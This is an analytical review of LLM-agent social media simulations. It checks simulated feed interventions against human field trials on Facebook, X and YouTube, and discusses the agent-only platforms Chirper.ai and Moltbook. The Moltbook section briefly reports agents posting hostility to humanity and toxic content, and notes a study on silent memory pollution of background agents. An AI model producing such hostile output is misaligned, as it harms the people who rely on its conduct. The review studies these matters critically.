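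Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma is currently the best of the four for simulating misinformation. That is reasonable for studies mainly about repetition, but matching one human bias is weak evidence about how a model shares posts or chooses friends. The models are also small and read the feeds alone. All five feeds were still in the prompt when the model gave its ratings, whereas a person would have forgotten most of them.

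When the researchers in this experiment repeated a run with the same feeds, the ratings were practically identical, even at a setting that is supposed to make the model's output more random. Changing the other posts in the feeds had a much larger effect, with differences between feeds accounting for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements themselves. Ten runs with the same posts would therefore look very reliable but could still give a different answer from ten runs with other posts.

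### Audits and what they can settle

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers audit a simulation before drawing scientific conclusions from it. Their scheme, TRAILS, lists choices that might affect the result. Some concern the simulated system, such as the model, the agents' memory, the network or the number of agents. Others concern how the prompt presents the same system, such as the layout of a persona, the order of instructions, or whether the agents are called A and B or Alice and Bob.

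An accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card turns this into a procedure. The researcher states the claim, chooses which features to vary, and decides before seeing the results how large a change would undermine the claim. The researcher also judges whether each feature corresponds to something meaningful in the real world. If it does and the result changes with it, the claim may hold only under certain conditions. If the result changes substantially with something that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points, the claim is labeled "implementation-sensitive".

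The Prisoner's Dilemma result clearly fails this test, since the same persona produces near-total cooperation or frequent defection depending on its layout. The echo chamber result is harder to judge. In the May study, most interactions crossed group lines when the starting network was fairly mixed (a same-group share of 0.462), but most stayed within groups when similar agents started out slightly more connected to each other (0.542). The researchers concluded that the echo chamber existed only in some kinds of network. In October, they called the result inconclusive because they had not specified in advance how much sorting would count as an echo chamber.

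People can also disagree about which settings are relevant. The researchers treat feed length and how often agents are active as irrelevant to their claim about echo chambers. But real platforms choose how many posts to show, and real users differ in how often they log in, so both would be meaningful conditions in a study of feed design. The card can't settle this disagreement, but it shows readers which settings the researchers treated as irrelevant.

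One objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Results from older agent-based models depend on starting conditions, and results from studies of people depend on who takes part and how researchers analyse the answers. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have routine ways to deal with this. Social scientists, for example, sometimes run every reasonable version of an analysis and report how often the conclusion holds. LLM simulations need an equivalent because they add a very large number of possible wordings, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will change the model's responses. This reply is convincing because a difference in how an agent responds to a list and a paragraph may be a fact only about that model, while a difference in how people respond to two wordings of a question is at least a fact about people.

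Another objection is cost, and the researchers answer that an audit can focus on the choices most likely to affect the claim. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* has a more specific checklist for personas, which asks researchers to publish the exact prompt, including rules such as the 90-degree threshold for "love", and to report the private persona separately from the public biography. They should say which attributes are meant to direct behaviour, remove components one at a time and in combination, and try other wordings and models. They should also compare the results with several kinds of human data and report the mismatches. Finally, they should vary whatever the conclusion is about. A study of platform design therefore has to change the design, such as the feed, and also has to change the personas to show whether its conclusion depends on them.

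Testing the baseline and the six 2025 reforms with four versions of the persona, four models and ten seeds would take 1,120 runs. Larooij and Törnberg's review estimates about $5 a run for a simulation of 100 agents, which would bring the total to about $5,600. The full platform of 500 agents would cost more. A cheaper start would be to compare the baseline with bridging and chronological order, using only the longest and shortest personas. If the results ranked the three feeds differently for each persona, there would be little reason to pay for the remaining runs before finding out which persona behaves more like people.

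## Comparing simulated effects with experiments on people

Researchers have tested new feeds on tens of thousands of real users, and most of the effects on political attitudes were small or undetectable. These trials are the most direct evidence of how changing a feed affects people. They are hard to use for checking simulations because the two kinds of study have mostly measured different things.

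### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The trial ran from October to December and covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), Princeton University's public affairs school. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

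*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about concluding that feed algorithms have no political effects. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, whichever feed they had been using before, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off, as the Meta trial had, and switching it on.

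Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

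Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news media. People who saw the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off. The difference may also have arisen because the two groups were different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so those on the chronological feed had probably chosen it, and they may have reacted to the algorithm more strongly than other users would.

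This affects how to read Larooij and Törnberg's simulated chronological feed. Their follower network grew during each run, so a chronological run shows what might happen on a platform that had used that order from the start. Meta's trial instead gave a chronological feed to people who had built up their friendships and follows over years. If the algorithm mainly affects whom people follow, the simulation could show a large difference and Meta's trial almost none, and both results could be correct. Researchers could test this by growing a simulated network under popularity ranking and switching to chronological order halfway through the run. The X result also fits the pattern in the opinion simulations, where changing whom agents heard from had more effect at the start of a run than after camps had formed.

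### Moving hostile and constructive posts

Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear and sends them to a server that reorders them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The journal version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), describes the method as a way around the platforms' sole control over such research.

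An LLM scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of them. The study lasted ten days, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. It then moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, and added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics in the other. Each experiment had its own control group.

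People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and the second about 5 points more, but this effect had disappeared by the end of the study. The changes to the feed had no significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X.

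The two interventions changed warmth by similar amounts, even though one changed the feed much more than the other. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them (11%) hostile. The first intervention cut the number of hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 a day, and the second raised it by 23%, or about four a day. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out an effect proportional to the number of hostile posts removed or added, but a simulation built on that assumption could be badly wrong about a stronger or weaker version of the same policy.

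*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes a longer and larger trial. Jonathan Stray and colleagues used an extension to test five ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. Across all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers' broader index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

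Two of the five methods had statistically significant effects on their own. One ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher and posts with insults or moral outrage lower, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added posts from reliable news organizations, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. Raising constructive posts without lowering hostile ones had no significant effect. The method closest to the bridging feed that Törnberg and colleagues simulated also had no significant effect. It replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

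The estimates for all five methods pointed towards less polarization. This is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give, because Stray and colleagues compared every method with the same control group. If polarization rose in that group by chance, all five methods would look effective.

Participants in the trial also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially those who received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. On average, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A ranking change can evidently affect engagement in opposite directions on different platforms, so there may be no single correct result for a simulation of social media in general to match.

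Stray and colleagues note that their 1.5-degree effect is close to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. The measures are slightly different because 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party, while 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards each party. The gap narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party.

### Which outcomes correspond

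Engagement is the easiest outcome to compare. In both the Meta trial and the X trial, people were more active with an algorithmic feed. The *EASE* simulations showed an effect in the same direction, but this agreement weakened or disappeared when the agents behaved more realistically.

Researchers have not yet reported the human data that would best compare with the simulated results on hostility. Törnberg and colleagues measured the toxicity of the comments that agents wrote, whereas the human trials have so far mostly reported what people saw and how they felt. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments written by their participants and plan to report the average toxicity of this writing in a companion study. That would be a fair test of whether people write less aggressively when their feeds are less aggressive, although everyone they were talking to would still have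 had the ordinary feed.

Larooij and Törnberg's main outcomes, cross-party ties and inequality of attention, have no good counterpart in the experiments on people. Gauthier and colleagues recorded whom people followed, and the share following at least one conservative account rose from 8% to 12% when the algorithm was switched on. But this doesn't show whether people followed more of their opponents, because some of the new followers were presumably conservatives. Inequality of attention is a property of a whole platform, so a trial that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't measure how changing everyone's feed would affect it.

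Conversely, the human trials mainly measured warmth towards the parties, which neither of the two ranking simulations measured. In simulation, bridging raised cross-party ties from 8% to 13%, while in the human trials it changed warmth by about a degree and a half on a feeling thermometer. Both effects look modest, but nobody knows how many degrees of warmth correspond to a given change in the network, so this doesn't show that the simulations and the trials agree.

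The opinion simulations differ from the human trials mostly in how fast opinions change. In the tests by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, a single post changed the opinions of even the most stubborn GPT-4.1-mini agents 37% of the time. On X, seven weeks of a different feed moved people's average opinion by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The scales and topics differ, but people would have to change their opinions very easily for the simulated rate to be realistic.

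### Adding news to a simulated feed

A simulation can also copy an intervention already tested on people, as Lucen Li and colleagues did in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. In one simulation, they compared several ways to get users to engage with reliable news.

Their agents run on GPT-4o mini, and each has only a name, an age, a gender and an education level. At each of 20 steps, an agent receives a new feed of 40 posts drawn at random from about 467,000 real Twitter/X posts. The posts appear in timestamp order, but the timestamps are random, so a post's position is unrelated to its content. The agent can like, comment on or repost any post, or follow its author. It cannot write its own posts, and its actions don't affect what other agents see.

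The researchers randomly assigned agents to an unchanged feed or to one of four interventions. The first replaced two random posts with news posts, and the second replaced four. The third added two news posts but displayed them as if a celebrity such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James had posted them. The fourth placed two news posts first and third in the feed.

| Feed | News posts shown | News engagements per step | News as a share of all engagement | Expected share if agents ignored what posts were about |
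|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.227 | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Four news posts added | 4.5 | 0.363 | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 2.5 | 0.347 | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Two added near the top | 2.5 | 1.618 | 40.8% | About 47% |

All four interventions increased engagement with news, and placing news near the top had by far the largest effect. It produced about 4.5 times as much news engagement as adding four posts at random positions. The interventions ranked in the same order across agents of different ages, genders and education levels.

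The last column is a benchmark calculated from the other figures. It shows the share of reactions that would go to news if agents ignored whether a post was news. The unchanged feed had an average of 0.517 news posts out of 40, so the benchmark is 1.3%. It rises to 6.2% with two extra news posts and 11.2% with four. The estimate for the top positions also uses a result, described below, about where agents' reactions fell. The agents' actual shares were close to the benchmark except in the celebrity condition, where the share was more than twice as high.

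The celebrity result may be partly due to the prompt, which told agents that they might see posts from celebrities marked as verified. Most of the increase came from reposts and follows rather than likes or comments, and an agent that follows Taylor Swift after seeing her name on a news story may be interested in her rather than in the story.

Li and colleagues started with 15,000 agents and dropped those that never reacted, which left 13,835. Of these, 2,447 had the unchanged feed, and each of the other conditions had between 2,827 and 2,878. If the groups were equal at the start, about 18% of agents with the unchanged feed never reacted, compared with 4% to 6% in the other conditions. The intervention may therefore affect whether an agent reacts at all, and a field experiment would usually keep users who never react in the analysis. Keeping them here would make the differences in engagement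 slightly larger, so dropping them doesn't explain the findings.

### The comparison with YouTube

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) provide the human benchmark in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who used the site enough during the study. For two weeks, a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every 10 minutes while the browser was open. This changed the user's viewing history, and YouTube's algorithm began to recommend more news.

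During those two weeks, news made up 16.4% of recommendations and 18.7% of videos watched in this group, compared with 7.7% and 3.6% in the control group. People in this group watched about one more news video per active day. A third group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which had no detectable effect on what they watched. Watching more news did not change people's political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs or their affective polarization.

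A news video watched in a day and a news post liked in a 40-post feed are too different to compare directly. Li and colleagues therefore divide the increase in the share of engagement that goes to news by the increase in the share of news shown. With two added posts, news rose by 4.93 percentage points as a share of the feed and by 6.55 points as a share of engagement:

6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33

With four added posts, the ratio is 10.98 / 9.86 = 1.11. For YouTube, Li and colleagues calculated from the public data that the share of news rose by 11.99 points in recommendations and 16.29 points in viewing, a ratio of 1.36. They conclude that the simulation and the human experiment show effects in the same direction and of similar size for each unit of added news.

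The match is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because a ratio near 1 is easy to get. An agent that ignores what posts are about will have a ratio of exactly 1 on average, since each extra percentage point of news in the feed adds one point of news to its reactions. An agent that picked posts at random would therefore also come fairly close to the human figure. To show that its agents resemble people, the simulation would have to match that figure clearly better than random choice does.

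The ratios also depend on how they are calculated. As a robustness check, Li and colleagues fitted a simpler linear model, in which the share of engagement going to news rose by 4.5 and 7.6 points, giving ratios of 0.91 and 0.77. The team reasonably prefers its main model because it suits skewed counts better, but the choice of model determines whether the simulated result is just above or just below the dice. Yu and colleagues' published averages give a human ratio of about 1.73 instead of 1.36. Depending on the calculation, the simulated and human ratios can be almost equal or differ by a factor of two.

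The ratio changed even among the same people. In the week after the extension stopped playing news videos, news still made up 19.0% of YouTube's recommendations to the group, but it fell to 8.7% of what they watched, about 7 points above the control group. If the control group's recommendations stayed near 8% news, the ratio that week was only about 0.6. A simulation that matched the earlier ratio would have missed this one, although neither the people nor the platform had changed.

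Agents and people also treated news differently, which a single ratio does not show. Without any intervention, news made up about 8% of the videos recommended to people but only about 4% of those they watched, so they chose news half as often as chance would predict. During the intervention, news made up a slightly larger share of what they watched than of what YouTube recommended. The agents stayed close to chance both with and without the intervention. The comparison is not exact, because people sometimes find videos by searching. But the intervention is supposed to change people's habit of avoiding news, and the agents show little sign of having that habit.

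The comparison is best treated as a first check for two other reasons. First, the behaviors being compared differ, since liking a post takes a second and is visible to other users, while watching a video takes minutes and is private. Second, the human result was already known, and two of the simulation paper's five authors, Muhammad Haroon and Magdalena Wojcieszak, had worked on the YouTube experiment. Nothing suggests that they adjusted the simulation to fit, but researchers who know the answer can't be fully sure that their method predicts it, because they may have unintentionally chosen that method because its results looked sensible.

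The comparison covered only the conditions with added news, for which a similar human trial existed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable human study exists for celebrity names or for placing news near the top. The good match for added news therefore provides little evidence about the largest effect in the simulation.

Better benchmarks may already exist. Stray and colleagues added news posts to real feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, which is much closer to the simulated intervention than the YouTube experiment is, and their extension recorded how participants reacted to posts. If Stray and colleagues calculated how often people engaged with the added news, Li and colleagues could compare people's likes with the agents' likes. The YouTube banner would be another useful test. It didn't work on people, so a simulation in which it worked would fail the test. That could happen because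 LLM agents tend to do what a prompt suggests, as when Piao and colleagues reduced polarization by telling agents to be open-minded.

### The first three posts

In the unchanged feed, 70% of the agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. If position made no difference, those posts would have received 7.5%. On average, a post in the top three got about 29 times as much engagement as one further down. The order was random, so the top posts can't have been more interesting on average. Li and colleagues report that the first post received the same engagement whether or not it was news.

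This explains nearly all of the effect of placing news near the top. If the first and third positions each receive a third of that 70%, two news posts there should attract about 47% of all engagement. The agents gave news 40.8%. The intervention moved news to the positions where agents react, and there is no sign that it made them more interested in news.

People also react more to posts near the top. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackie Chan and colleagues that found an effect of rank in the same direction. But people have different reasons for it. They may stop scrolling before the thirtieth post, whereas an LLM receives all 40 as one long text, and LLMs are known to use some parts of a long text more than others. The order of posts in the prompt may therefore affect the agents for reasons unrelated to how people read a feed.

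The size of this bias could decide which intervention looks best. Suppose the first three posts receive a share p of all engagement, divided equally. Two news posts in the first and third positions would then receive 2p/3, while four posts in random positions would receive 4/40, or 10%, on average. If p is 70%, the two top posts receive 47%. If people gave the first three posts only 20% of their engagement, the two top posts would receive 13%. If p were below 15%, adding four posts at random would work better. Before relying on the simulated ranking of the two methods, a platform would want to measure p for its human users, which it could do directly from its own records.

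Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect and suggest separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. A study could do this by labeling each post with its screen position and listing the posts in random order. If agents reacted mostly to the posts listed first, the effect would come from how the model processes text. If they followed the labels, the model might have learned that people prefer the top of a feed, but the strength of that preference would still need to be checked against human data. A more realistic design would show the agent a few posts at a time and let it leave, with the chance of leaving based on how far real users scroll.

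Other tests of ranking rules could have the same problem, since most simulators also give the LLM a whole feed in one prompt. The effect appeared in Li and colleagues' study even though their prompt, unlike Shirani and Bayati's, did not tell agents that higher posts get more reactions. Shorter feeds might weaken the effect. Researchers can check for it by showing agents the same posts in several random orders before testing any ranking rule.

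### Publishing the prediction first

Li and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers use the simulation to make predictions before running the experiment on people. This removes most of the doubts about the YouTube comparison, since researchers couldn't choose a measure because it happened to fit, and the LLM couldn't have read about the result in its training data.

Their simulation makes predictions that nobody has tested on people in a comparable trial. It predicts that two news posts near the top of a feed will get about seven times as much engagement as two posts at random positions, and about 4.5 times as much as four posts at random positions. Researchers could test both predictions in one trial with a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues built, which can add and reorder posts. The celebrity condition would be harder to test because showing users news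 that Taylor Swift never posted would deceive them and misuse her name. An ethical version would need celebrities who agreed to share the stories.

Before the first participant joins, the researchers should publish the exact prompts, the model version, the outcome they will measure and a range for each expected effect. They should also publish simple competing predictions, such as that the intervention has no effect, or that people react to a post's position and ignore its topic. Experts could add their own forecasts. If people engaged twice as much with news near the top, the simulation would have predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and the simple rule about position would have predicted the direction too.

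Testing several interventions in the same trial would make a lucky guess less likely. A random guess has a 1 in 2 chance of ranking two interventions correctly, 1 in 6 for three, and 1 in 120 for five. The set should include some that researchers expect to fail, such as the YouTube banner, because a simulator that always predicts success will look accurate if every intervention in the trial works.

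The trial must also be able to measure the outcome precisely. The two most effective methods in the trial by Stray and colleagues reduced polarization by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. No affordable trial could show which is better, so researchers could not confirm that a simulation had ranked them correctly. Engagement with particular posts is a better choice for a first test, since the interventions may change it severalfold and an extension can record it directly. Researchers could test predictions about attitudes once they know whether the agents react to posts as people do.

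*Independently testing prosocial interventions* (Grüning, Kamin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a workshop of 31 experts, who found that independent researchers often can't test designs on live platforms and waste effort building the same tools repeatedly. The experts recommended sharing knowledge and infrastructure. A shared extension could let several simulation teams enter predictions for the same trial. This would cost much less than running a trial for each team, and would show which ways of building agents predict best.

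## Observing platforms where every user is an AI agent

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are social platforms meant only for AI agents. Their users post for weeks or months, and no researcher chooses the personas or ends the run. Records from these platforms are direct evidence of how agents behave as a population. They are at most indirect evidence of how people would behave on a platform with the same design, which is what most simulations try to find out. As in the cooperation experiment, agents can match people's overall behaviour for different reasons, and many Moltbook agents present themselves as AI assistants, not as people.

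The second question is becoming practical. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive wants billions of the company's Muse agents to work together in a network. If agents read one another's output on that scale, designers will need to know how a ranking rule affects agents, whether or not it affects people the same way.

### A year on Chirper.ai

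Chirper.ai resembles X. A person creates an agent by writing a short description of its identity and interests, called a backstory, and the platform then runs the agent without further help. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the platform used a pool of different LLMs. At each turn, the LLM picks an action, such as posting, replying, liking, following another agent or looking up trending posts. Each agent has a memory of its past actions.

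*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyses 7 million English posts and over a million interactions by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. It measures similarity between agents by converting each post into numbers that represent its meaning and comparing each agent's average. Agents in the same cluster of the follower network were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different clusters. Agents were also 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts were similar to theirs at the time as to follow random ones. The similarity between connected agents therefore comes partly from homophily, the tendency to follow similar agents, and not only from connected agents growing alike.

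Connected agents also grew more alike, and their similarity rose about sixfold over a year. The same happened among agents without a backstory, and agents' posts gradually moved away from their backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but it would also happen if every agent on the platform drifted towards the same style, whoever it followed. There is some sign of such a drift, because the posts became easier over time for an automatic detector to recognize as AI-written. Tracking the similarity of agents that never connected would help separate the two explanations.

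About 31% of the agents published at least one toxic post, meaning one that Perspective API scored above 0.5. The average agent published about 220 posts, so if all agents were equally active, a 1 in 600 chance of toxicity per post would be enough to produce this figure. Agents with toxic posts received somewhat more engagement than others, but 80% of them received slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, so toxicity probably did not attract most of the attention.

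Hashemi and Macy then compared the follower network with published figures for people. They used assortativity, which is 0 when ties are unrelated to a trait and 1 when ties connect only users who share it. For politics, they also divided the observed number of ties by the number that random mixing would produce.

| Measure | Chirper agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assortativity by toxic posting | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
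| Assortativity by political leaning | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Cross-party ties, relative to random mixing | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Same-party ties, relative to random mixing | 1.23 | 1.40 |

Toxic agents clustered together less than toxic people do. The political results are harder to interpret, because agents look less divided than people on one measure and more divided on another. The political network contains 1,678 liberal agents and only 310 conservative ones, so 74% of random ties would be within a party. Even if every tie were within a party, the same-party ratio would be only 1.36, below the human figure of 1.40.

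The imbalance may also explain the low assortativity. The two ratios depend on how many agents each side has, while assortativity depends on how many ties each side has. If the conservative agents had very few ties, most ties would join two liberals even if agents ignored politics when forming them, so the cross-party ratio would be low without much homophily. The figures in the table are consistent if conservatives, who make up 16% of these agents, account for only about 5% of the ends of ties. On that reading, the agents showed a weak preference for their own side, much weaker than in the simulated networks that Larooij and Törnberg built.

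Conservative posts were more toxic than liberal ones on average, by a little under half a standard deviation. The difference may reflect the backstories people wrote or how an LLM portrays conservative speech, so it is not evidence about human conservatives.

Hashemi and Macy also tested a prompt called Chain of Social Thought, which reminds an agent to consider the harm a post might do. They asked each of 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether it would share one of those posts again. The half that received the reminder were 43% less willing. The researchers point out that this measures stated intentions, not later posting. The reminder also gives a strong hint about the right answer. A better test would be to add the reminder to half of the agents' everyday prompts and count their toxic posts over the next month.

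### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum similar to Reddit, with topic communities called submolts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. Most agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that operates an agent on its owner's computer. The owner installs a file of instructions for using Moltbook, the agent registers, and the owner confirms by email and a post on X. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and stops until the next round. Since early February, rounds have come every 30 minutes.

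Votes affect what agents see. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists three ways to order a feed (Hot, New and Top) and notes that moderators can pin posts.

Attention became very unequal almost immediately. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes in the first 12 days, compared with 0.601 for the number of posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over 40 days, 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. Comments were more evenly spread. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

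Heavy concentration is also common on human platforms. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) examined over 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found human-like patterns in how activity and popularity vary and how attention fades. Unlike on human platforms, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion. Like the friendship paradox, the shared patterns are too common to be good evidence that agents resemble people.

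Some of the concentration could come from ranking, if early upvotes make a post more visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest this partly because a post's length and other features barely predicted its upvotes, while its number of comments correlated moderately with them (0.32). But some votes seem to have had little to do with the feed. The five accounts with the highest reputation scores averaged only ten posts each, and the researchers think these scores came from outside normal activity. A Gini coefficient can't show whether votes are concentrated because of a feedback loop or because of manipulation.

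Agents also rarely conversed with each other. About 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and 86% of discussions contained no reply to a comment. Downvotes made up less than 1% of votes on posts. OASIS agents readily added dislikes to comments that already had one, so they would have been a poor guide to voting on Moltbook.

### Changing the checklist

Moltbook's operators changed their instructions several times, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after each change. They conclude, on mixed evidence, that hard limits work immediately and that general advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist.

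In their most striking case, the platform began limiting new agents on 8 February to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day activity fell by 88%, from 32.9 actions to 4.0. Nearly all of the fall came from comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4, while posts only went from 3.8 to 3.6. A limit of 20 comments can't by itself explain an average of 0.4, and the average number of posts stayed above the limit of three. The agents that joined after 8 February were probably different in other ways. A few days later, for example, the platform filled with automated posts while commenting almost stopped.

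The checklist was redesigned around 1 March, and the new version told agents to upvote anything they enjoyed and not to post merely because time had passed. The share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, though the researchers had only four days of data. Daily posts fell by 48%, but posting had more than doubled the week before, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

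### How far owners steered the agents

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared hostility to humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) argues that people were responsible for most of this. Li reasons that an agent following its schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will make the intervals less regular. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. None of the six viral themes started with an author who clearly posted at regular intervals.

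Irregular timing is an unreliable sign of human involvement, though. A script that publishes ten posts six seconds apart, waits four hours and repeats would score about 3, well into the human-influenced range, without any human involvement. Bursts like this are common on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study and found that 99 had irregular timing, typically with gaps of under four minutes between actions, which they took as evidence of automation.

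Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote or requested the posts.

The number of people who owned Moltbook's agents is uncertain. The security company Wiz, cited by Li, found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, almost all with a single agent. Agents that were registered in bulk and never posted could account for much of the difference. A few operators had a large effect, since four accounts produced 32% of the comments in Li's data, nearly all on 5 February. Price and colleagues conclude that public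 records aren't enough to determine how much of the activity was autonomous.

Owners can also influence an agent without dictating its posts. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June. Among 30,076 regularly active agents, each agent's output became less varied over the weeks, and different agents became slightly more alike. Some agents were exceptions. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 suggest that the owners of unusual agents gave them distinctive material and replaced it when the output became repetitive. Frequent intervention was not enough on its own. Owners who care about originality may also choose better models or write better initial instructions, so the study can't show how much the new material contributed.

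### When agents see what other agents like

Experiments can test the influence of popularity more directly. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran groups of 12 agents for six rounds. The agents debated four platform policy questions, such as whether feeds should be chronological by default, and started evenly divided between support and opposition. In each round, they wrote a short post, reported their stance and voted on other agents' posts. One condition showed them five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes, while the control condition showed them only the topic.

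The agents that saw the feed ended up using very slightly more similar words. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1, similarity rose by 0.008 with four small models and by 0.011 with three larger ones. The increase was statistically clear in both sets of models and appeared on all four topics.

The effect on stance was less consistent. For each question, the researchers chose one side in advance and tracked the agents that began on it. With the small models, the feed reduced the share that stayed on that side by 3.9 percentage points. Most of this came from Qwen 3.5 4B, where the share fell by 12.5 points, while Gemma 4 E4B showed no change. With the larger models, the average fall was 1 point and could easily be due to chance. Popular posts can evidently make agents sound more alike without bringing them to the same opinion.

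The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of popularity, because agents in the control condition saw no posts by others. Reading any five posts might have had the same effect. Usman and Williamson recommend adding a group that sees posts in no particular order. Another group could see the same posts in the same order with the number of likes displayed, which would separate the effect of a visible count from the effect of ranking.

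*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tests the effect of visible counts more directly. Agents choose items from a shared catalogue one after another. Some can see how many earlier agents recommended each item, while others choose independently. The researchers run several separate "worlds" from the same starting point, as in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. If the same item wins in every world, its appeal probably explains its success, but if different items win, early recommendations must have mattered. The researchers report that agents are prone to herding that doesn't correct itself. Moltbook has only one world, so nobody can check whether its most popular posts would be popular again.

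### Separating the feed from everything else

Agent platforms offer far more activity than most simulations, and they last long enough to reveal slow changes, such as agents drifting away from their backstories. However, individual agents may not stay active that long. On Moltbook, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive at least two days before the 40-day study ended. A change in average behaviour over time may therefore come from agents leaving and others arriving.

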